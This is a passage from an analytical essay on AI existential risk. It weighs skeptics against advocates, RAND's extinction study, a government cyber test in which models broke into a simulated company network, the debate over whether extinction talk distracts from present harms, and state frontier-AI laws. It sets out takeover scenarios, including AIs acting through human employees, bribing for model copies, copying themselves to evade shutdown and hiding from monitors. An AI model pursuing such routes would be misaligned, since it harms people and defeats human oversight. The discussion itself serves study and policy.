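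Kruel also argues that recursive self-improvement might be like an antimatter bomb, physically possible but economically infeasible. Half a gram of antimatter would make a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but he cites an estimate that producing that much would take 2 billion years. Even a method a million times faster would need 2,000 years. The same objection applies equally to any wonder weapon that a superintelligence might invent, but it is weaker against a plan that uses things people already mass-produce, such as computers, drones and industrial chemicals.

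Kruel also thought an AI could not build its own industry in secret. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, so the AI would need either the help of a whole civilisation or advanced "nanotech assemblers", hypothetical machines that build objects from individual molecules. Stolen money would not be enough, because running companies with real employees takes practical knowledge, constant contact with people and, above all, time. He thought an AI could not create another Intel or Apple within a few years without its makers noticing, even if it used false identities or front men.

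This is a good objection to a takeover in days, and to one that depends on secrecy. But everyone with power depends on a whole civilisation. No head of state can make a smartphone either, and presidents and generals get what they need by paying, persuading or commanding other people. A company run by an AI doesn't have to be secret either. If its owners wanted the AI to run it and the profits were good, they would see the company growing and welcome it.

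### Walsh on intelligence and power

*Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, a newspaper article by Walsh (2025), turned this doubt into a general principle. He wrote that intelligent people overestimate the importance of intelligence, and that "It's not intelligence that's the risk. It's power." He expected AGI to exist within existing power structures, not to overthrow them, and to face competition because "My AGI is going to be competing against your AGI". He accepted that AGI might arrive in his lifetime, so his reassurance does not depend on machines remaining weak.

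Walsh gave no evidence for the principle, but some is easy to find. The cleverest people seldom run countries, and many leaders are not especially clever. Advocates can answer that differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on human decisions. But one person alone in a forest has little power over chimpanzees. Humans became dominant because very many of them cooperated and passed on what they learned over thousands of years.

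The comparison with chimpanzees therefore supports the skeptics if an AI is a lone newcomer, as Kruel pictured it, but supports the advocates if the AI starts with the knowledge people have accumulated and can work in large numbers. Current models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies already run them in teams, so they are less like Kruel's stranded experts than he supposed.

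Competition between AGIs is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It is uncertain whether AIs would restrain one another, as the experiments with teams of agents suggest. Even if no single AI could win, the struggle could kill the people caught up in it. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, rival states put drone fleets under the control of evenly matched AIs and program them to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. The machines on both sides obey, and each small violation triggers a larger response. Leaders who want to stop look weak to their own citizens, and the war spreads until almost everyone is dead.

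### Five scenarios, from vague to precise

Walsh applied his distinction to particular dangers in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (September 2026). An AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Walsh reduced the many proposed scenarios to five and ordered them from vaguest to most precise, which he argued was also roughly the order from least to most probable.

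Walsh thinks the least probable scenario is that a superintelligence kills us by some method we cannot imagine. He compares predicting such a method to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. This comparison helps the advocates, because a nuclear war would kill the dog whether or not it could imagine one. A scenario can be vague and still probable. Walsh's better answer is that superintelligence may still be some time away, although he admits that AI's recent success with one of the hardest problems in mathematics makes this less comforting.

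Walsh next considers Bostrom's paperclip maker, an AI that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. He replies that this "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that the AI would need planning permission for its factories, the public would object, interest groups would go to court, and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. He concludes that "a lot of friction in the world" stops even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else.

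This kind of friction works well against someone who announces an unpopular plan and has less power than the state. The paperclip maker in the thought experiment would have reason to keep its plan quiet and to become more powerful than the state. It could ask permission for one profitable factory at a time, and companies with good lawyers often get such permission. Courts also depend on police to enforce their judgments, so planning law can restrain an AI only while those who enforce the law are stronger than the AI. Walsh is right that people who argue AI is an existential risk have to explain how an AI would become that strong. But his answer would be complete only if the institutions he relies on could not change or come to depend on AI.

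*Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, a summary of the article in India's Free Press Journal, lists the remaining scenarios as an engineered pandemic, nuclear war and social disruption through misinformation. On pandemics, Walsh cites a Stanford experiment in which researchers used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory made for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. He takes some comfort from the fact that diseases that spread easily tend to be less deadly (COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity), and that one that kills its victims too fast has less chance to spread.

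He notes that mistakes and technical faults have almost started a nuclear war several times. Military networks are supposed to be disconnected from the internet, but the computer worm Stuxnet crossed a similar gap in 2010 on a USB drive and disabled Iranian centrifuges. An AI might also start a war without controlling the weapons, by generating false intelligence that leads commanders to use them.

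None of these three scenarios requires planning permission. In the mail-order laboratory scenario, someone with a design and a modest budget can get other people to do the physical work. With false intelligence and misinformation, the people who are deceived even do the damage themselves. Walsh implicitly concedes that an AI is most dangerous when it does not have to build anything by ranking these scenarios above the paperclip maker.

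### How an AI might act through people

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy for readers who respond to talk of extinction by asking "But how?" Kruel had asked for much the same explanation. The taxonomy includes a story for each of its five categories, and none begins with an AI that already has physical power. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recounts that Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

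| Who intends the killing | Where the physical power comes from |
|---|---|
| Nobody | People give robots jobs, legal rights and public office |
| States | Governments hand control of drone fleets to AI |
| Institutions | Robotics companies own fleets that can mine, manufacture and fight |
| Individuals | Terrorists use simulated worlds to train themselves and their AI systems |
| AI itself | AIs run companies through human employees, and one of them obtains robots from a manufacturer |

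The story in which nobody intends any harm is the most direct reply to Walsh. Politicians begin by promising to follow the advice of their AI advisers, which are better than people at discussing policy and avoiding scandals. Many voters benefit. Some countries later let AIs stand for office, and robots become most of the workforce and consumers, and eventually most of the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. The planning offices and courts keep working throughout, but they no longer serve people, who protest but lack the votes or money to change anything.

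The story about an AI with its own intent to kill is closer to Kruel's concerns. At first a strong taboo forbids AGI systems from affecting anyone without consent, so they work inside closed facilities and employees carry out their instructions outside. Companies run this way do better than their rivals, and people entrust them with more and more decisions. Meanwhile, a weaker AI that runs a social media service asks a robotics company for robots to entertain its viewers, and the company supplies them at a discount for the publicity. The AI then sends one of the robots with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company, who gives it a copy of the AGI. When the two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots, a large minority of people accept them as a government and win the war for them.

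These are stories, and like Kruel's conjunctive chain, each has many steps and gives no probability for any of them. The timelines are also very short, with humanoid robots commonplace from 2027 and joining the workforce as legal persons in 2030. A skeptic may reasonably doubt every step. But the stories show a possibility that Kruel leaves out when he considers only secret factories or no factories, which is that people build them willingly. They also show that an AI could exploit divisions between people, as Kruel's experts might have done in Rome.

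An AI could also increase its numbers much faster than the 100 experts could. With access to its own files, it could run on many machines at once, and switching off one copy would not stop the others. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and people have an independent 99% chance of finding each. The chance of finding them all is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. Finding every real copy would be much easier than this suggests, because the copies would resemble each other and a method that detected one would probably detect many. The most capable models also need specialised chips, most of which are in large data centres whose owners can see what is running on them.

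### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, examined the physical side of the question in more detail. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

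They considered three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.
- **Pathogens.** The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
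- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could. An AI would have to get them produced without international monitors stopping it.

Complete extinction would be very hard to achieve. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 people out of 8 billion, a disease would have to kill 99.99995%.

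RAND and Walsh disagree about two of these methods. Walsh relies on the trade-off between how easily a disease spreads and how deadly it is, but RAND's team did not think this would protect people from a deliberately designed combination. Walsh also considers nuclear war a more probable route to extinction than a pandemic, whereas RAND found that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. Walsh may still be right that an AI is more likely to start a nuclear war. Such a war could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone if the survivors never recovered.

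The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people once society began to collapse. Vermeer considers this very hard but not impossible, and thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety.

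This study is the most careful support that Kruel's and Walsh's argument has received, but it does not go as far as they might wish. Vermeer's team set out to show that no extinction scenario was convincing and found two that it could not dismiss. It also studied only three methods, all deliberate attacks. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is true of attacks but does not cover Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, in which solar panels gradually cover farmland.

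The other limitation is using extinction as the test. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule, because they only need to make resistance hopeless. An AI that did the same would have caused an existential catastrophe as defined at the start, even if everyone survived. It would also no longer have to hide from monitors or kill isolated communities quickly.

### A company network in five hours

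An AI does not need a factory to break into a computer network, and the evidence about this ability changed quickly in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on the hardest simulated company network the UK institute had built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. The new network, Zero Energy, had stronger security, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in.

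Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test with the security firm SpecterOps. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
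|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed, even on this network. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times out of twelve about 5% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the difference between the two models is too large to be luck.

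The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access, which gave it a head start. Real companies often have people who look for intruders and disconnect them. Thesis9 points out that the result does not mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company. However, the incidents at Anthropic had already shown that models can break into real systems.

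Kruel's argument is weak against this kind of power. He thought an AI's plans would take years of dealing with real people, but the test took hours and cost little. Walsh's argument about friction is also fairly weak here, because an intruder doesn't have to wait for approvals such as planning permission. His point about rivals is more useful, since defenders can use equally capable models to find weaknesses first. But they would still have to repair every important weakness, because an attacker may need only one.

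Control of a network also gives some control over whatever is connected to it, such as money, messages and industrial equipment. Of the items on RAND's list, this would help an AI gain control of physical systems and perhaps hide its actions. How much it would help depends on the target. Stuxnet shows that software can destroy machines, but it is much easier to destroy a centrifuge than to build one, or to shut down a power station than to keep it running for ten years. The AI Security Institute's test did not involve any of this work.

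The skeptics' case about physical power remains strongest on whether an AI could continue without people. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people still mine the materials, run the power stations and repair the equipment. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, so an AI trying to keep running would have a reason to keep people alive until robots could do this work without help. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the AI rulers keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained until their robots have built an economy that no longer needs people, and only then start using the humans as raw material.

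## Does worry about extinction take attention from harms happening now?

AI already helps criminals attack computers, spreads false information and makes biased decisions, and many critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from these problems. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines.

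The complaint can be a value judgement that present harms deserve more effort than a possible extinction, or that the benefits of AI are worth the risk and fear should not delay them. It can also be a causal claim that concern about extinction reduces the attention and money that present harms receive. Someone can put present harms first and still doubt the causal claim.

### Which harms should come first?

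In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz urged computer scientists to "focus intensively" on five near-term risks:

| Risk | How it does harm | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | A system that learned its behaviour fails in a situation its makers did not foresee | Checking systems beforehand and monitoring them as they run |
| Cyberattacks | An attacker alters the data a system learns from, or the preferences it acts on | Using AI to recognise malware and abnormal behaviour |
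| Misread instructions | A system carries out an order too literally | Systems that work out what people intend, and ask |
| Shared control | A person suddenly has to take over from a machine without knowing what is going on | Systems that predict when they will need a person and give that person the necessary information |
| Economic effects | Automation widens the gap between output per head and typical wages | Policies that share the gains broadly |

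Some of these risks had already caused harm. Confusion when pilots took over from autopilots had contributed to airline accidents, and Dietterich and Horvitz thought automation was at least partly responsible for the gap in wages. They asked companies and government agencies for more work on software quality, cybersecurity and collaboration between people and computers. They also wanted longer-term research and gave two examples: a panel the AAAI had organised in 2008 and 2009, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which was planning centuries of research.

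Present and long-term risks overlap. Dietterich and Horvitz listed the economy under both, and they thought many stories about runaway superintelligence were extreme cases of misread instructions. Their case for putting present risks first depended on their judgement that the risk of losing control was very small and far in the future.

*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published in July 2025 by Brookings, a US research institute, gives a more recent version of the argument. It says that policymakers have limited resources and should spend most of them on urgent harms, though they will eventually have to deal with existential risk. It also argued that there was plenty of time, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that its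 agents were carrying out research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though often with human help. This removes the main support for the claim that there is plenty of time, but doesn't refute the argument about limited resources.

Putting the nearest harm first also ignores how long each harm takes to prepare for. If a harm is 12 years away and takes 15 years to prepare for, people are already three years late, whereas they can wait a year to start on a harm that is two years away and takes one year to prepare for. Brookings discusses an example in which someone pours water into the empty bed of Lake Michigan and doubles the amount every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see, after 80 the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. Brookings answers that exponential growth cannot continue forever and may not last long in AI. That is true,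 but planners who do not know when the growth will stop cannot safely assume that it will stop in time.

### Agar on benefits and delay

Agar worried about losing the benefits of AI rather than neglecting its present harms. He compared concern about superintelligence to concern about an invasion from space. He was glad that some people had it, but did not want it to "distract our focus" from the problems that AI could help solve.

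Agar's main example was CanceRx, an imagined system that would learn from cancer patients' records. Pedro Domingos, the machine-learning researcher who came up with it, thought that finding the patterns would take machine learning because cancers differ from one another and keep mutating, and a single tissue sample can yield billions of data points. Agar also expected machine learning to help with climate change and global poverty.

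It is not clear that caution about superintelligence would delay any of this. CanceRx does not need to be an AGI, and Agar wrote that many of the benefits would come from solving complex problems rather than from trying to build conscious robots. According to Agar, Bostrom wanted to delay human-level AI, which would not affect a specialised cancer program. The two kinds of AI are harder to separate today, because companies build general models and then apply them to many fields. Halting work on the most capable models would probably also delay some medical uses.

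Agar's comparison with a morning jog is weaker than his cancer example. A jogger risks only his own life, can stop whenever he likes, and may live longer because of the exercise. With AI, a few companies choose a risk that everyone bears, and nobody can opt out. A closer comparison would be a factory in a town that makes a valuable medicine and has a small chance of exploding. The residents might reasonably accept it, but they would first expect someone to ask them, estimate the danger and inspect the plant.

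Agar could reply that a delay also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it, such as cancer patients who die waiting. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that five million more people would die during a five-year delay. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 5 million/8 billion, or about 1 in 1,600. If AI would save ten million lives a year, the threshold would be about 1 in 160. Counting future generations would make delay easier to justify. These figures are only illustrations, and the two sides would need to estimate both how many lives AI would save and how much a delay would lower the risk. Agar thought a delay would not lower the risk at all, because he expected the solution to the control problem to come from AI research. Whether or not he was right about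 that, the jogger example does not strengthen his case.

### Where should a donation go?

Kruel asked about priorities in terms of money. In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* he imagined a donor who believes that unfriendly AI will wipe out humanity with a probability of 60%, and that some other danger will do so with a probability of 10%. The loss is the same in both cases. If *A* is the chance of solving the AI problem and *B* the chance of solving the other, the two efforts are equally valuable when

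0.6 × *A* = 0.1 × *B*

which means that *A* is one-sixth of *B*. For example, a 5% chance of solving the AI problem is worth 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and so is a 30% chance of solving the other, since 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The larger risk therefore deserves no more money than the smaller one if it is six times harder to reduce. Kruel added that a donor could easily underestimate the difficulty of making AI friendly by that much.

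The principle is right, and it applies equally to a choice between extinction and a present harm. But a donor needs to know how much another gift would change each chance, not just how large each chance is, because a problem that people will probably solve may already have all the money it can use.

Kruel's formula also doesn't account for the need to survive both dangers. If the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Removing the AI risk would raise this to 90%, a gain of 54 percentage points, while removing the other risk would raise it to only 40%, a gain of 4 points. On these figures, the AI risk would have to be more than 13 times harder to reduce before the two deserved equal funding. Kruel's example therefore favours work on AI more than he thought, provided the donor believes the 60% figure.

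He also doubted that SIAI was the right organisation to receive the money. He worried that its research might make AGI easier to build, and that spies or traitors might steal that research. A system that was almost friendly might produce something worse than extinction, and the people in charge might not be altruistic. He gave no probabilities for these dangers, so they are reasons to investigate the charity rather than an estimate of its value.

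#### Karnofsky's critique and Muehlhauser's reply

Two months later, SIAI received a more thorough examination from Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, called the reduction of existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" but declined to recommend this particular charity. He made three main objections:

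- Even an AGI that its makers had carefully designed to be friendly would be extremely dangerous. If SIAI launched one after 100 of the best-qualified people had checked its theory, he thought the chance of disaster would be above 90%.
- SIAI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the user, while an agent would also carry out the plan. He thought AGI could work as a tool, which would be much safer.
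- SIAI was preparing for a very specific future. He put the chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at more than 90%.

Karnofsky also found few impressive endorsements of SIAI and little sign that it tested its own abilities. In 2009 SIAI lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund for later use, partly to give SIAI a reason to improve.

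In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then SIAI's executive director, agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its leaders had often managed it irrationally. The institute had obtained court judgments against the two former employees responsible for a theft, but had recovered only several thousand dollars. Muehlhauser thought reforming SIAI would still be easier than starting again, because it already had donors, staff and experience.

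Muehlhauser argued that AI differs from other existential risks because a friendly superintelligence could prevent the rest, whereas making biotechnology safe would not reduce the risk from AI. In Kruel's example, success with AI would raise the chance of survival from 36% to 100%. This depends on the superintelligence being both powerful and friendly, and Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make it friendly. Muehlhauser also denied that the case for concern depends on a fast takeoff. He thought machines would eventually do most tasks for economic reasons, and might not do what people want.

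Muehlhauser and Karnofsky were both partly right. Muehlhauser predicted that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh would have strong incentives to build an agent. By 2026 the leading companies were all competing to build agents. Karnofsky was right that a theory designed for one kind of AI might not fit the kind that arrived, since nobody writes out the goals of today's learned networks. But whether training gives a model the goals its makers intended is still a central question, so his 90% estimate that friendly goals would be irrelevant looks too high.

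#### When the stakes are enormous

Some of SIAI's supporters told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Muehlhauser quotes Bostrom's calculation that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth ten million lives. Present harms would almost always count for less in such a comparison, which helps explain why people who work on them see the argument as a threat.

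Karnofsky rejected this reasoning as a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for five dollars and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the price. Anyone could get the same result by inventing a larger reward. Muehlhauser did not defend the argument either, and said that SIAI's case depends on the probability not being tiny. Someone who accepts this still has to show that the risk is substantial and that the money would reduce it, however many future people are at stake.

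### Does reading about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such a trade-off occurs in people's opinions. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

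One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effects of reading the existential risk headlines.

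| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
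| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would probably pass that test by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *p*-values upwards.

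If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms would have fallen. Six of the seven rose slightly, though only one rise was statistically significant. The other fell by 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment, but this fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. The unadjusted *p*-value in June was 0.45, which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

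This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people indifferent to bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants answered only once, and even the control group had lived through a year of public argument about extinction. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislature has to divide limited time between them. The experiments included a ranking task, which is closer to that kind of choice because only one harm can come first, but Hoes and Gilardi based their main test on the ratings.

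Describing the result in a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. One advocate went further in the post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, writing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That may be so for public opinion, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

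Warnings about extinction may not be very effective at winning attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for AI policy and campaigning organisations, argue that such messages have not produced lasting public action. They found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If they are right, advocates have a practical reason to talk about present harms. But a message that fails with the public can still persuade a few ministers or wealthy donors, which surveys of the public would not detect.

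### Money, coverage and political attention

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the distraction claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They identified four ways talk of extinction might do harm: by attracting investment to AI, by letting technology executives dominate policy debates, by helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and by turning legislators' attention towards future systems. For each, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether present harms are neglected as a result.

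Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have increased both investment and fear. They also note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy debates and usually played down the risks.

Their evidence on funding is that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money. In 2021, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after extinction had become front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and an increase does not rule out distraction. If a foundation raises its spending on bias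 from $10 million to $12 million, but would otherwise have raised it to $15 million, the distraction has cost $3 million, though nobody can directly observe what the foundation would otherwise have spent.

The evidence on media coverage has the same gap. Hoes and Gilardi cite research showing that alarmist reports about AI often discuss existential themes, and Swoboda and colleagues cite Google data showing that searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. Neither finding shows which articles editors would have published in place of those about existential risk.

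Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This counts against the idea that fear of extinction had dominated politics, though California has since enacted a successor to the bill. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do little about existential risk, so work on one problem could take researchers away from the other.

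Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such speculation hinders efforts to regulate AI's present harms. They mention that the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, and that the SB 1047 bill referred to models "not yet known to exist". These examples show that the idea reached powerful people, but not what those people neglected as a result, which a review of academic papers cannot establish. Their list of people who brought existential risk into US policymaking also oddly includes Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the idea as religious speculation.

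Brookings reports that the international AI meetings of 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety, but that policymakers at the 2025 Paris summit moved away from existential risk. Researchers might eventually be able to measure whether worry about extinction takes attention from present harms by checking whether work on those harms grew when interest in extinction fell.

### Do the same measures serve both ends?

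Advocates often reply that the two concerns support each other. Swoboda and colleagues argue that regulating current harms may also reduce existential risk. One reason, given in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), is that present systems could make other existential dangers worse without becoming superintelligent, in which case some present harms are also steps towards a catastrophe.

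Two American state laws can be used to check this reply. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and a New York State Assembly bill (2026), share much of their wording.

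Both laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and they put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

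The laws set the threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could still want protection from all of these incidents.

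Of Dietterich and Horvitz's five risks, these laws deal most directly with cyberattacks. Developers have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they assess dangerous abilities. Bugs and misread instructions count under the definition only if they lead to one of the listed kinds of disaster, and economic effects and bias do not count at all. A hiring program that unfairly rejected a million applicants would harm far more than 50 people, but it would not kill or injure them in a single incident.

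Some provisions have wider uses. Developers must publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which could help ordinary customers. According to the California Legislature, SB 53 also protects employees who report AI safety violations and begins planning for CalCompute, a public computing service meant to support "safe and equitable" research. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final law has no whistleblower protections and does not require outside audits.

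The advocates' reply is therefore right about security and public information, but it does not apply to most of the harms that critics say are neglected. Those harms need their own laws, and legislators have been passing some. MultiState notes that in 2025 New York also adopted rules on chatbots and on labelling synthetic media. ZwillGen (2025) found other states working on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. This is evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophe leaves no room for anything else, but the other laws might still have been stronger without that concern.

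The laws also have gaps in the area they cover. Claude's break-ins at real organisations in 2026 would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents, because nobody reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to deceive it. Unless a model deceives its developer, the developer generally has to report an incident only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened.

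## What did other AI researchers think, and who has changed position?

Dietterich and Horvitz, who wrote as leaders of their field, put present harms first because they judged loss of control to be unlikely. Few people had tried to measure whether most of the field agreed with them. Kruel made an early attempt in 2011, when he began emailing researchers questions about AI and its risks.

### Kruel's questions and some of the answers

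Kruel wrote to each person as "a noted expert", explained that he represented no publication or university, and asked permission to publish the answers on LessWrong. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* gives the final version of his questions. Three of them matter most here:

- By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that is roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, if no catastrophe halts progress?
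- How probable is it that such an AI would modify itself until it was vastly superhuman within hours, within days, or within five years?
- If someone creates an AI that can modify itself and is not provably safe, how probable is it that humanity will be extinct within 100 years as a result?

The extinction question assumes that the AI already exists, so a belief that AI is far away would not explain a low answer. The condition about proof excludes very little, because nobody knows how to prove that a general AI is safe.

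According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 37 people took part and 20 gave a full set of dates. The median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. The table shows how much individual answers varied.

| Respondent | Human-level AI (10%, 50%, 90%) | Vastly superhuman within days | Within five years | Extinction, if the AI is "badly done" |
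|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind | 2018, 2028, 2050 | "Could be very fast, could be impossible" | No separate answer | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | Not asked | "High for the next few decades" | Not asked | "Low for the next few months" |
| Michael Littman, AI researcher | 2050, 2062, 2112 | Essentially zero | 1% | Essentially zero |
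| Brandon Rohrer, roboticist | 2032, 2052, 2072 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Tim Finin, computer scientist | In 20, 100, 200 years | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes, AI researcher | Rejected the question | Zero | Zero | Zero |
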